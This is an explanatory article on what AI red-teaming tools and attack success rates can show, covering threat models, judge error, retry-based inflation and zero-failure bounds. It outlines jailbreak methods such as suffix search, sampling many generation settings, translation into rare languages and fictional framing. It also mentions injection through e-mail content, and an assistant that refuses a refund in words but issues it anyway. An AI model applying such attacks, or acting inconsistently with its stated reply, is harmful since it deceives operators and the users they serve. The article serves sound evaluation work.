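# What AI red-teaming results can and cannot show: matching tool outputs to threat models

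## Red-teaming tools, their outputs and the threat model

Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it. The US military was using the term by the 1960s, when it modelled the behaviour of the Soviet Union (*Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, 2024). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines an AI red team as a group of evaluators who search a system for vulnerabilities, limitations and ways to misuse it. But according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), the field has no consensus on the scope of the work, its structure or the criteria for assessing it.

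Red teams used to report mostly qualitative results, such as a weakness and the conversation that exposed it. Increasingly, they also report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that count as successful. Some studies count every attempt and others count the goals behind the attempts, which can change the rate considerably. People routinely use ASRs to claim that one system is more vulnerable than another or that a fix worked, but Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the rates often don't support such claims.

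Software now carries out much of the attacking in AI red-teaming. A red-teaming tool, which some papers call a scanner, sends attacks to an AI system, judges the responses and reports the results. Guidance on interpreting those results is incomplete. NAAIMES, an international network for AI measurement and evaluation, has published a best-practice document for automated evaluations (2026), but the document excludes both red-team testing and the interpretation of results.

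### From attack to report

*Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) examines four open-source tools for testing large language models and finds that they share the same basic design. An attack generator supplies prompts to the target. It either draws them from a fixed list or has a language model write them during the run, sometimes using a description of the target system and a list of rules that system should obey. A judge then evaluates the target's responses. A simple judge searches each response for particular strings. A more elaborate one is another language model instructed to classify the response, and it may give a reason for its verdict. The tool then compiles the verdicts into a report.

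In attacks that run over several turns of conversation, the judge's verdict also determines whether the conversation continues. A mistaken verdict of success therefore makes the recorded result wrong and ends the attack early.

The target is the model or application under attack, together with its settings, tools and safeguards. Changing the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before the user's input) therefore creates a different target, even if the model stays the same. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) criticises AI red-teaming tools for focusing heavily on the model and ignoring much of the software around it in a working product.

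At the judging stage, the success criterion is the definition of a violation that the evaluators want to apply, such as a breach of company policy as an expert would rule on it. The judge is the rule, model or person that decides in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues stress that people want to draw conclusions about the criterion, but the published rate comes from the judge, which is often a poor proxy for it.

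### What a tool hands over

Tools differ in their reporting level, that is, in how much of a run they give out. Take an invented run against a hotel's booking assistant, with 40 attack goals (specific violations that the attacker tries to bring about) and five attempts at each, so 200 attempts in all. At the lowest reporting level the hotel receives a summary metric:

> Attack success rate: 1.5%

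A tool that gives out logs adds a record of every attempt. One of the 200 could look like this:

> Attempt 117. Goal 24: obtain another guest's phone number. Try 2 of 5. Prompt and response: full text attached. Judge's verdict: no violation. Judge's reason: the assistant declined. Actions taken by the assistant: no record. Response time: 3.8 seconds.

Metadata are facts about the run itself:

> The target was build 3.2 of the booking assistant with system prompt 7. The run used version 12 of the attack set, which was in English only, and allowed 5 tries for each of 40 goals. The judge was a language model using version 4 of its instructions. There were 12 timeouts, which were entered as "no violation". The run skipped all tests that need incoming mail.

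The percentage alone does not show whether it is based on attempts or goals. With the logs, the hotel can see that three attempts succeeded and that two of them pursued the same goal, so the success rate is 1.5% of attempts but 5% of goals. It can also re-examine attempt 117, in which the assistant refused in its reply but the log does not record what it did in the booking system. If the assistant could have leaked the phone number through that system, the outcome of the attempt is unknown, regardless of what is in the verdict field.

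According to the metadata, 12 attempts never received a response, and the tool counted them with the attempts that the assistant resisted. Without the three successes, the summary would have reported a 0% success rate. It would not have distinguished the 188 attempts that got a response from the 12 that did not, or from the tests that never ran, so missing results would have looked like a measured zero.

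The platform in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) keeps fuller records. For every attack, it stores the prompt, the response, the scorer's evaluation, the timing and the model's identity. It then condenses these traces into "findings", each representing one vulnerability or safety failure. Findings are useful for repair work, but a reader who received only the findings from a clean run would see an empty list. In *AI security testing*, the *AI Exchange* of OWASP, a community that publishes guidance on software security, sensibly recommends that testers set minimum coverage criteria in advance and explicitly report untested threat categories, because "coverage gaps are findings".

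Evaluators also need to settle the reporting level before the run. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many faults in published rates cannot feasibly be corrected afterwards unless the experiment was logged in great detail. They ran new experiments for their own case study because the existing logs were not enough. According to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*, OWASP warns buyers against scores that nobody can reproduce and, in its criteria for choosing a vendor, asks for logs that allow an exact replay of a multi-step attack.

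### Who the attacker is

A hypothetical shop runs a support assistant that reads customers' e-mails and can issue refunds. Its owners are most worried about an outsider who can only send e-mail, may keep trying for weeks, and wants a refund he has no right to. A red-teaming tool sends the assistant 520 chat prompts, the same number as in AdvBench, a widely cited set of adversarial prompts. It reports 0 successes.

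How much the shop can learn from this about the outsider depends on how the 520 prompts relate to him. To work that out, the shop must first write down who he is. This description, called a threat model, states who attacks, what they want, what they know and can reach, how often they may try, and what counts as success.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines a threat model as a set of assumptions about the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The paper is about inputs that trick classifiers into errors, but its reason for requiring a threat model also applies here. Without one, a security claim is either unfalsifiable or trivially false. If the shop says only that its assistant is "secure", a critic can refute the claim by imagining an attacker who rewrites the model's weights, and the shop can dismiss any real break by replying that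 it never had that attacker in mind. A stated threat model prevents both. An attack from outside the stated conditions may still be important, but it does not refute the claim.

Each part of the threat model needs a counterpart in the records. For the shop the pairs look like this:

| Part of the threat model | The shop's outsider | Record that a result needs |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | An unauthorised refund | The attack goals that the tool pursued |
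| Knowledge | Whatever an outsider can learn about the assistant | What the attack generator had to work with: system prompt, refund rules, details of the safeguards |
| Access | Incoming e-mail only | The channel of each attack, and the parts of the application that were running |
| Permitted attempts | Retries over weeks | Attempts per goal, the time span, and whether later attempts used earlier replies |
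| Criterion of success | Money goes out without entitlement | The judge's rule, and a check of the refunds that the system issued |

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes attackers who want to disrupt a service, make it act against its purpose, extract private information, or get round restrictions on its use. The unauthorised refund belongs with the attacks that make a system act against its purpose. A prompt set that tries to extract forbidden text from a chatbot pursues a different goal, and its success rate measures a different risk. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that includes attacks on robots, describes two attacks whose success rates nobody can meaningfully rank. One triggers a hidden backdoor to produce a chosen behaviour, and the other uses a visual patch to make the system do its task badly. The same problem arises within a single application, such as the banking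 chatbot in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026), where prompts from outside banking can produce a paradoxical rate.

An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box (the whole system, including the model's weights) to black-box (next to nothing). Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works, following the old cryptographic principle that a method's security should not depend on keeping the method secret. Robustness against such an attacker implies robustness against a less informed one, but the reverse does not hold, so a reader has to know what information the attack generator had.

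NIST separates query access, which lets an attacker send prompts to the model, from resource control, which lets an attacker alter documents, web pages or other material that the model will read while it works. Resource control is dangerous because language models receive data and instructions through the same channel, so text inside a document can act as a command. The outsider's e-mail looks more like resource control, since it arrives as material for the assistant to process, although a customer who writes to a support desk is in some sense also its user. The tool used chat prompts, and the shop would have to establish whether that difference matters for this assistant.

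The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the number of attack rounds among the factors that can significantly change what a red team finds. But the number of permitted attempts is not enough to describe an attacker, because an adaptive attacker also changes the attack in response to what the target does. For example, 520 unrelated prompts and 520 successive tries at one refund represent very different attackers, even though the number of attempts is the same. Carlini and colleagues considered evaluations against non-adaptive attacks, such as a fixed attack set, to be "of very limited utility".

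A chat transcript alone cannot show whether an attack obtained a refund. An assistant can refuse a refund in its reply and issue it anyway, or promise a refund and never make one. A judge that reads only the reply gets both cases wrong. To catch them, evaluators need a state check, which independently examines what happened in the application. For the shop, this means checking the refund ledger.

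CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues that a tool's design features determine which threat models it can address, and that an ill-fitting tool can lead testers to false conclusions. OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling* tells buyers to distinguish testing with realistic threat models from "jailbreak-only" offerings, which only try to get a model to ignore its restrictions. Good records cannot make up for a gap in the threat model, and *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* notes that most AI experts fail to consider insider risks. The shop's threat model, for example, covers an outsider but not an employee who knows the refund rules, so even a thorough result about the outsider does not show what the employee could do.

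### What happened, what would happen, and what is acceptable

Even when a run is fully documented, people use it to support claims of quite different scope. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish three kinds of claim with an imaginary medical trial, in which 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on the standard one. Reporting those survival rates is a descriptive claim about the patients in the trial. The claim that the new treatment would do better among patients in general is inferential, and it depends on how the trial's patients relate to other patients. The claim that the treatment is superior is evaluative, and it depends on side effects and cost as well as survival.

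For the shop, the descriptive claim is that the tool recorded no successful attack in 520 prompts. This is the most modest of the three claims, but even a claim about the run itself can mislead without the metadata, as the hotel's twelve timeouts show.

The inferential claim is about what would happen across all the attacks that the threat model covers. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows how badly this claim can fail. Suppose a system misbehaves only on one kind of input, which the test almost never includes and real attackers almost always use. The test can find no failures, however many prompts it contains, while nearly every real attack succeeds. Without an assumption that links the attacks in the test to those in deployment, zero failures in the test put no upper limit on the failure rate in deployment. Kaur also argues against treating a harm rate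 as a property of the model alone. The observed rate depends jointly on the model, the attack procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling, so a change to any of the last four can change the rate even if the model stays the same.

"Safe enough to launch" is an evaluative claim that depends on how bad each possible mistake would be, which no attack log contains. In Kaur's version, let *L* be the harm of releasing an unsafe system divided by the harm of delaying a safe one. Release is the better choice only if the odds that the system is unsafe are at most 1 to *L*. Somebody who considers an unsafe release a hundred times worse than a needless delay should therefore release only if those odds are at most 1 to 100. A shop that caps refunds at ten pounds and a shop that refunds airline tickets could reasonably make different decisions from identical red-teaming results.

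### Looking for a failure or estimating a rate

Red teams also differ in their goals. Some look for a single existing failure. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red teaming a kind of "existence proof" and exempt it from most of their criticism because it isn't meant to measure anything. If somebody obtains an unauthorised refund and can do it again, the assistant is vulnerable, and it hardly matters how many earlier attempts failed. By Kaur's calculation, if the procedure would produce such a finding wrongly with probability ε, a reproduced finding multiplies the odds that the system is capable of the failure by 1/ε, so a one-in-twenty chance of error gives a factor of 20. When failures are rare, a run that finds none barely changes those odds.

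Other red teams want to know how often attacks succeed, which calls for nearly the opposite working habits from hunting for a failure. Someone hunting for a failure should follow hunches, concentrate on whatever looks weak and stop on success, but each of these habits biases an estimate of the success rate. An estimate needs a defined population of attacks, a rule for sampling from it and a fixed unit of counting. The unit is easy to get wrong. When an expert sends a hundred probes and bases each on the reply to the last, Kaur counts one trial, because the probes are not independent. Independent repetition would mean restarting the whole campaign with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over.

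Estimating a failure rate from random tests can miss rare failures that an adversary could find. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion random inputs. A million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of hitting the failure, yet an adversary who searches for it may find it. They describe robustness as a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works. How much a failed search tells us therefore depends on how capable the searchers were. CSET compares AI evaluation to hiring a team to break into a bank vault, where a break-in clearly demonstrates a vulnerability and a vault that stays locked is evidence that the security works. That seems right if the team is skilled and has plenty of time, but much less so if it makes only a superficial attempt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also cautions that bugs frequently evade detection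 when red teams have limited access or resources.

A summary shows 0 both when a search for failures finds none and when a sample happens to contain none. Before the shop uses its own 0, it has to find out whether the 520 prompts amounted to a search or a sample.

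## What an attack success rate measures

If the shop's 520 prompts were a sample, its 0 is an estimate of how often attacks of this kind succeed in general, which nobody has observed. In a position paper from NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, Chouldechova and colleagues work out what that quantity is and when two estimates of it can be compared. They use tools from the social sciences, where researchers have long measured things that no instrument reads directly, such as how democratic a country is.

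### The rate behind the rate

A more exact kind of threat model has three parts. The success criterion, *s*, takes a request and the response to it, and returns 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. *D* is a probability distribution over attack goals, so it describes what attackers want and how often they want it. The conditions, *C*, are the attacker's resources, information and constraints, including whether they can develop an attack on the target itself or have to prepare it on another model.

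Together with a rule for counting successes, these three parts define the true rate, *a*, which is the probability that an attack carried out under *C* on a goal drawn from *D* meets *s*. A run can only approximate *a*, because evaluators have to replace each part with something they can use. The ASR is the rate they get after replacing *s* with a judge, *D* with a finite list of prompts, and *C* with a protocol (one attack method, with particular settings and a particular number of attempts).

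For the shop, *s* is money paid to someone not entitled to it, *D* is the range of undeserved refunds outsiders would try to get, and *C* is e-mail access with weeks of retries. Its tool substituted a judge that read replies for *s* and a set of 520 chat prompts for *D*. Either substitution can fail separately, and the percentage looks the same whichever one failed.

An ASR can be meaningless even when violations are precisely defined. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine evaluators who define a violation as any response containing the word "hibiscus". The resulting ASR would be worthless even if a judge applied that rule perfectly. Real studies make a milder version of this mistake when they count every refusal as safe and every compliant answer as unsafe.

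A comparison of two ASRs must meet two requirements. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two true rates must be worth comparing. The medical trial would fail this requirement if the researchers compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. Recruiting more patients would not help, and neither would a confidence interval, which only describes sampling variation. The second, measurement validity, is that each ASR must measure its own true rate accurately. The trial would fail this requirement if the hospital kept careless records of deaths in one of the two groups.

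An earlier workshop version, *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory* (Chouldechova et al., 2024), took the stricter position that ASRs generally should not be compared across time, settings or systems. The later position is more useful because evaluators can design a study to meet its two requirements. Red teams that only look for examples of failure don't need to meet them, but each example still has to violate the criterion, not just be flagged by the judge.

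### One goal, many attempts

Jailbreaking studies usually report the share of goals met. A one-shot rate uses one response per goal. When a goal receives several attempts, evaluators need a rule for combining the results. A "Top-1 of *K*" rate counts a goal as met if any of *K* responses succeeds. Different studies use "Top-1" for different calculations, so readers can't infer the rule from the label.

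The choice matters a great deal. Suppose that every attempt at a goal succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. All *K* attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so

> P(at least one success in K attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt has a probability *p* = 0.01 of success, the probability of at least one success is about 60% after 90 attempts and 98% after 392. The probability rises only because there are more attempts, since the target is equally vulnerable throughout.

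The number 392 comes from a published comparison of two jailbreak methods, Generation Exploitation and the established GCG, on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat. Generation Exploitation's inventors ran the comparison, reported ASRs of 0.89 for their method and 0.31 for GCG, and concluded that theirs was more effective. GCG searches for a string of characters to add to the request. For each goal, they ran 500 steps of that search, then generated a single response with the final string. Generation Exploitation samples many responses under different generation settings, in this case 8 under each of 49 settings, for a total of 392. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the judge assessed only that one. So 0.31 is a one-shot rate, while 0.89 is close to a Top-1 of 392.

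The 500 steps of search also take compute, and an attacker may care more about that than about the number of responses. This threat model is reasonable and could be used to defend the comparison, but it requires giving both methods the same amount of compute and the same rule for counting successes. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a simpler fix, which is to test responses to 392 of the 500 strings that GCG produced during its search. They don't claim that GCG would win, only that we can't tell from 0.89 and 0.31 which method is better.

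A Top-1 rate can still be appropriate. The outsider targeting the shop can keep trying for weeks, so a one-shot rate would understate what he can do. He will also know when he has succeeded, because the money arrives. Somebody who wants dangerous instructions must also recognise the one correct answer among 392, and a Top-1 rate doesn't account for that difficulty unless the protocol includes a way of choosing.

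### Why the average is not enough

The formula applies to one goal at a time. Take 100 goals with an average *p* of 0.01. If every goal has *p* = 0.01, 392 attempts at each goal will achieve about 98 of the goals. If attempts at one goal always succeed and attempts at the other 99 never do, the average is the same, but 392 attempts at each goal will achieve only one.

Chouldechova and colleagues found this effect when they reran the Generation Exploitation experiment. They used the same 100 harmful requests and 49 settings, but took 49 responses for each combination to separate the effect of the settings from the effect of retrying. On the 13B model, the one-shot ASR stayed around 0.2 under nearly all settings, while the Top-1 rate rose with temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. Higher temperatures made some requests less likely to succeed, but moved many others from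 practically no chance of success to a slight one, which is often enough for at least one success in 49 attempts. The original study attributed the model's increased vulnerability to the settings themselves. The new runs suggest that most of the increase came from combining random output with many retries, although on the smaller 7B model the one-shot rate also rose noticeably with temperature.

Differences between goals also affect extrapolation to more attempts. For a single goal with fixed *p*, the chance that every attempt has failed shrinks exponentially as attempts increase. Over many goals, the average of these chances usually declines more slowly. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examines earlier experiments in which the negative logarithm of the average success rate fell as a power of the number of attempts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk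 in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) derives a law of this kind by assuming that success probabilities vary between goals according to a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1. After many attempts *N*, the share of goals still unmet is then proportional to N^(−α), where α is small if many goals have probabilities close to 0. With α = 0.5, quadrupling the number of attempts only halves that share. To predict the success rate at 500 attempts from a test with 5, evaluators therefore need separate results for each goal.

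### Plain repetition as a baseline

If retries alone can raise an ASR so much, a jailbreak given many attempts should at least beat the same number of plain requests. Published studies often compare it with a single plain request instead. Chu and colleagues tested 17 jailbreak methods with about 50 attempts per goal. Chouldechova and colleagues took the 160 harmful prompts from that study and sent each one, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at a very high temperature of 2.0. The Top-1 rate was 0.83. In the original study, the best jailbreak reached 0.88 on that model, and most of the others stayed below 0.6. The two teams used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a score below 0.6 with 50 attempts is not evidence that a jailbreak works better than repeating the plain request.

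Llama 2 dates from 2023, so its success rates are no guide to those of current systems. Chouldechova and colleagues used it to replicate published experiments and make a point about method. The point about retries follows from arithmetic and does not depend on the model.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise under milder conditions, sending 50 harmful requests to the same 7B model 100 times each at a temperature of 0.8, the default in a popular program for running models. A judge that only looked for refusal phrases gave an ASR of 100%, a classifier gave 80%, and a language model with detailed scoring instructions gave 50%. One author's informal reading put the figure at about 42%. Even that is far above the rate for a single plain request, so repetition seems to expose real failures. However, the classifier came from the Generation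 Exploitation study, as did the judge used by Chouldechova and colleagues, so their 0.83 could well be too high for the same reason.

Nguyen and colleagues also reversed a ranking by changing the protocol. On another small model, a method that rewrites requests scored 64% with up to 25 responses per goal, and a method that wraps them in fictional scenarios scored 32% with one. When both had at most five responses, the rewriting method fell to 16% and the fictional scenarios rose to 66%. The change also cut the rewriting method from five parallel searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal. Nguyen and colleagues ran each version only once and claim no statistical significance.

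Trying an attack in several configurations gives it extra attempts, which a single success rate can hide. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested one jailbreak method in nine configurations on 100 prompts. The best configuration succeeded on 69 prompts, the average one on about 40, and at least one of the nine on 88. For a second method, with 36 configurations, the corresponding figures were 81, 16 and 100. The average applies to an attacker who picks a configuration blindly, the best to one who already knows which to pick, and the last to one who tries them all. Papers tend to report the best, which probably also overstates the attack's success slightly, because the configuration that did best on the tested prompts may do worse on new ones.

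### What the judge adds and removes

So far the judge has mostly been a nuisance in the background. Its effect on the ASR can be calculated. Let TPR, the true-positive rate, be the share of real violations that the judge flags, and FPR, the false-positive rate, the share of harmless responses that it flags by mistake. With one response per goal, a share *a* of the responses are real violations and 1 − *a* are not. The judge flags TPR · a of the first kind and FPR · (1 − a) of the second, so

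> expected ASR = TPR · a + FPR · (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues apply this to two systems that are equally vulnerable, with *a* = 0.5. The judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly, yet the first system scores 0.46 and the second 0.60.

The difference arises because the judge makes different mistakes on the two systems. The figures imply that on the first system it catches 76% of violations and wrongly flags 16% of harmless responses. Out of 100 responses, it therefore flags 38 of the 50 violations and 8 of the 50 harmless ones, 46 in all. On the second system it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so it flags 45 violations and 15 harmless responses, 60 in all. A reader who knew only that the judge was 80% accurate on both would wrongly conclude that the second system was clearly less safe, and a larger test would make that reader more confident of it.

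If neither system ever committed a violation, *a* would be 0 and the expected ASR would equal the judge's false-positive rate, which is 16% for the first system and 30% for the second. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule that the raw rate is too high when *a* is below FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR) and too low when *a* is above it. That threshold is 0.40 for the first system and 0.75 for the second, so at a true rate of 0.5 the same judge would understate the first system's ASR and overstate the second's.

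Published tests have found that the accuracy of language-model judges ranges from near chance to about 80%, so assuming 80% is not pessimistic. There is also reason to expect judges' errors to differ between targets. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook a safe behaviour peculiar to Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this error with other models.

Judges' errors can also differ between attack methods. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, requests translated into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic had a success rate of 96.0% according to the judge that looks for refusal phrases and 2.7% according to the language model that followed detailed instructions. The researchers read the 50 final responses from one target and found that 31 simply translated the request back into English. Disagreement between judges does not normally show which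 one is wrong, but these 31 responses contain neither a refusal nor any help, so the judge that looks for refusal phrases was wrong to count them as successes.

Retries increase the number of false successes as well as real ones. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses will wrongly count 39.5% of goals as met after 50 attempts at each, if its mistakes are independent. In practice, a judge's mistakes probably cluster on certain goals, which would make the inflation smaller. Still, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a case in which the attack with the highest ASR dropped to the lowest once the evaluators corrected for false positives. It recommends collecting several flagged responses for each goal instead of stopping at the first.

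### Correcting for the judge

Since the formula links the ASR to the true rate, evaluators can also solve it for the true rate:

> a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the two systems above, this gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60, both equal to 0.5. Epidemiologists have long used this correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and Lee and colleagues adapt it to language-model judges. To find the two error rates, people have to label a set of responses that the judge has also labelled, and the confidence interval must allow for the limited size of both that set and the test. In one of their examples, where the judge has the second system's error rates, they need about 200 human-labelled responses to get an interval narrower than 10 percentage points, even if the test is unlimited in size.

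Measuring the judge's error rates once and applying the same correction to every system saves on labelling costs, but *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that it can give wrong results. If evaluators corrected the first system's 0.46 with the error rates from the second, they would get (0.46 − 0.30) / 0.60, or about 0.27, roughly half the true rate. In Fiedler's test on exam questions, a shared correction ranked the weaker of two models first with high confidence. The correction also becomes unstable when the judge is poor, because the denominator approaches zero as TPR approaches FPR, and small errors in the labelled set then cause large changes in the result.

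Reports should therefore give corrected rates alongside the raw ones. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the boundaries of their assignment, reports both. Its main result is the number of mechanically verified violations plus those flagged by the judge. It presents the figure corrected for judge error only as a check on how much the result could change. That seems the right priority when the error rates come from a small pilot.

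### "Harmful" prompts that violate nothing

Even an accurate count of compliant answers is misleading if the prompts were harmless to answer. Chouldechova and colleagues became suspicious of the 160 prompts used by Chu and colleagues because models often answered them without a jailbreak. The published one-shot rates for plain requests ranged from 0.31 to 0.52 across models and reached 0.8 to 0.94 in some categories. Rates that high mean either that the models were remarkably unsafe or that the prompts were not very harmful.

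The prompts were supposed to break the usage policies of major AI companies, but one in the adult-content category asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asked how subscriptions to adult websites work. Chu and colleagues reported that political activities had the highest attack success rate on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, over 0.80, despite OpenAI's explicit prohibition. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten prompts in that category with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Answering one of them would clearly have violated the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly permissible. Many only asked whether the model *could* do something, such as write campaign material for particular groups. Llama 3 answered one of these by saying that it could and asking for details, which hardly violates the policy.

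The problem is the list of prompts, which poorly represents the goals in *D*. A better judge of compliance would not fix this, because the models did comply. The plain repetition experiment used the same 160 prompts, so some of the successes in its 0.83 are presumably answers to harmless questions. The comparison with the published jailbreaks is still valid because both sides used the same list, but 0.83 should not be quoted as a rate of harmful behaviour.

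Comparisons between categories of risk have a related weakness. Nobody calibrates the difficulty of the prompts, so the hate speech prompts may be much harder for a model to handle safely than the adult content prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues accept such comparisons if the prompts in each category are drawn from what users ask a deployed system. The difference then describes how often the system misbehaves in each category in ordinary use, but it does not show that the system is inherently weaker in one of them.

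### Which faults a reader can find and repair

A reader's chances of noticing these faults depend on the reporting level, and noticing a fault is often easier than correcting it.

| Fault | Summary | Logs | Metadata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rates rest on different numbers of attempts | Hidden, unless the summary states the counting rule | Reader can recount both rates for the same number of attempts, if every attempt is there | Shows the mismatch but cannot correct it |
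| Judge error | Hidden | People can relabel responses and estimate TPR and FPR | Identifies the judge, so a reader can look for tests of it |
| Harmless prompts on the list | Hidden, though a high rate without any attack is a warning | Reader can remove bad prompts and recount | Identifies the list, which may be public |
| Only the best configuration reported | Hidden | Repairable if the logs cover the other configurations | Shows how many configurations the evaluators tried, if they recorded it |

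Logs of many attempts can be used to estimate the success rate for fewer attempts, but not for more. Suppose the logs contain 392 independent responses for a goal and the judge flagged 4 of them. One response picked at random has about a 1% chance of being flagged, and a random five have about a 5% chance of including a flagged one. Averaging the one-response figures over all goals would give Generation Exploitation a one-shot rate to compare with GCG's. GCG's results can't be converted into a Top-1 of 392, because there is only one response per goal. Similarly, if a run stops at the first flagged response and that flag was a mistake, the logs can't show whether a later attempt would have succeeded. In adaptive attacks, each prompt depends on the previous reply, so picking five attempts at random does not reproduce what an attacker with five attempts would have done.

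Relabelling has limits. The hotel could read all 200 of its records in an afternoon, but a large run needs a sample, and when violations are rare, a random sample contains too few of them to estimate how many the judge misses. Some logs keep only the response that a scoring model selected, so relabelling them can't show how the judge handles the rest.

These gaps support the warning by Chouldechova and colleagues that repair often needs very detailed logs. Nguyen and colleagues say such logs should include, at a minimum, every prompt and response in order, failed calls and retries, the scores that caused a search to stop, any judge output that the software could not interpret, and the exact versions and settings of the target, the attack and the judge. Nguyen and colleagues do not claim to have kept all of this themselves. Even the settings behind the 0.83 are unclear, because the main text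 of the paper attributes it to the 7B model and 50 responses per prompt, while the appendix mentions the 13B model for these prompts and 49 responses.

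## How much a result of zero successes can show

Suppose the shop's tool received a response to all 520 prompts and its judge made no mistakes. The result of 0 in 520 is then genuine, but the true success rate could still be somewhat above zero. The usual way to calculate how high it could be comes from medicine, where doctors have the same problem with a new treatment that has not harmed anyone yet.

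### The rule of three

Hanley and Lippman-Hand described the calculation in 1983 in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*. If none of *n* patients had a certain complication, their rule of three puts the upper 95% confidence limit for its probability at about 3/n. As with repeated attempts at one goal, the chance of no success in *n* independent trials is (1 − p)^n, where *p* is the true success rate. The upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

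> (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 520 trials the limit is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. If the true rate were any higher, fewer than 5% of such runs would produce no successes. The probability that the rate is below 0.57% also depends on what the shop had reason to believe before the run, so it is not necessarily 95%.

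In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming no deaths in their series of keyhole operations. Eypasch and colleagues applied it to published series in which no patient had lost a limb or died because of an injured blood vessel. Depending on the series, the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100.

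The shop's outsider can retry for weeks, so a limit of 0.57% per attempt does not rule out an eventual success. If each attempt had a 0.57% chance of success, 200 independent attempts would have a 68% chance of succeeding at least once. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) makes the same point about widely used models, where the volume of use can make an improbable failure certain to happen eventually.

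Many evaluations calculate error bars from the standard error, √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed rate. When p̂ is 0, the standard error is also 0, so zero successes in three prompts looks as certain as zero in three million. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, criticise this method, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT). In their simulations with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one instead. For 0 in 520, the upper limit of the Wilson interval is 0.73%. The exact method behind the rule of three gives 0.71% for a two-sided interval, a difference that hardly matters compared with the mistake of reporting an error bar of zero.

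The judge has a larger effect on the limit. If it catches only half of all violations, the limit doubles to about 1.1%. If it never checks the refund ledger, the run sets no limit on how often the assistant issues a refund while saying it has refused. Attempts with unknown outcomes cannot count towards *n*.

### Clean results from vulnerable systems

The same formula gives the chance of a clean result for an assumed true rate. With 520 prompts and a true rate of 1 in 1,000, that chance is 0.999^520, or 59.4%, so an evaluator who treated every clean result as proof of safety would pass this system more often than not. Kaur calls this false certification. Its probability falls to 0.5% at a true rate of 1 in 100 and rises to 94.9% at 1 in 10,000.

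Evaluators can avoid much of the trouble by choosing a tolerance for the attack success rate before the run. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) describes a rule that stops after enough consecutive failures to support a claim that the rate is below the tolerance. For a tolerance of 1%, that takes 299 failed attacks. If the true rate were 0.5%, all 299 attacks would still fail about 22% of the time. Evaluators would then be correct to report a rate below 1%, but not a rate of 0%.

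Zero successes can also mislead when a run covers many categories. Suppose the shop's 520 prompts had covered 40 kinds of refund fraud, with 13 prompts for each. For a kind chosen in advance, 0 in 13 gives an upper limit of 21%. But if all 40 kinds had a true rate just above that, about two of them would show no successes by luck, and a report that picked out those two and applied the 21% limit would be wrong about both. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) notes that medicine, engineering and safety certification share this problem, and that a guarantee about many unobserved events has to allow for their number.

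### How far a clean result should shift the odds

An upper limit does not say how much more confident the shop should be after the run than before. Kaur answers this by comparing two hypotheses about the target. Under the worse one, each trial finds a violation with probability *q*₁, and under the better one with probability *q*₀. A clean result in *n* independent trials multiplies the odds of the worse hypothesis by

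> [(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]^n

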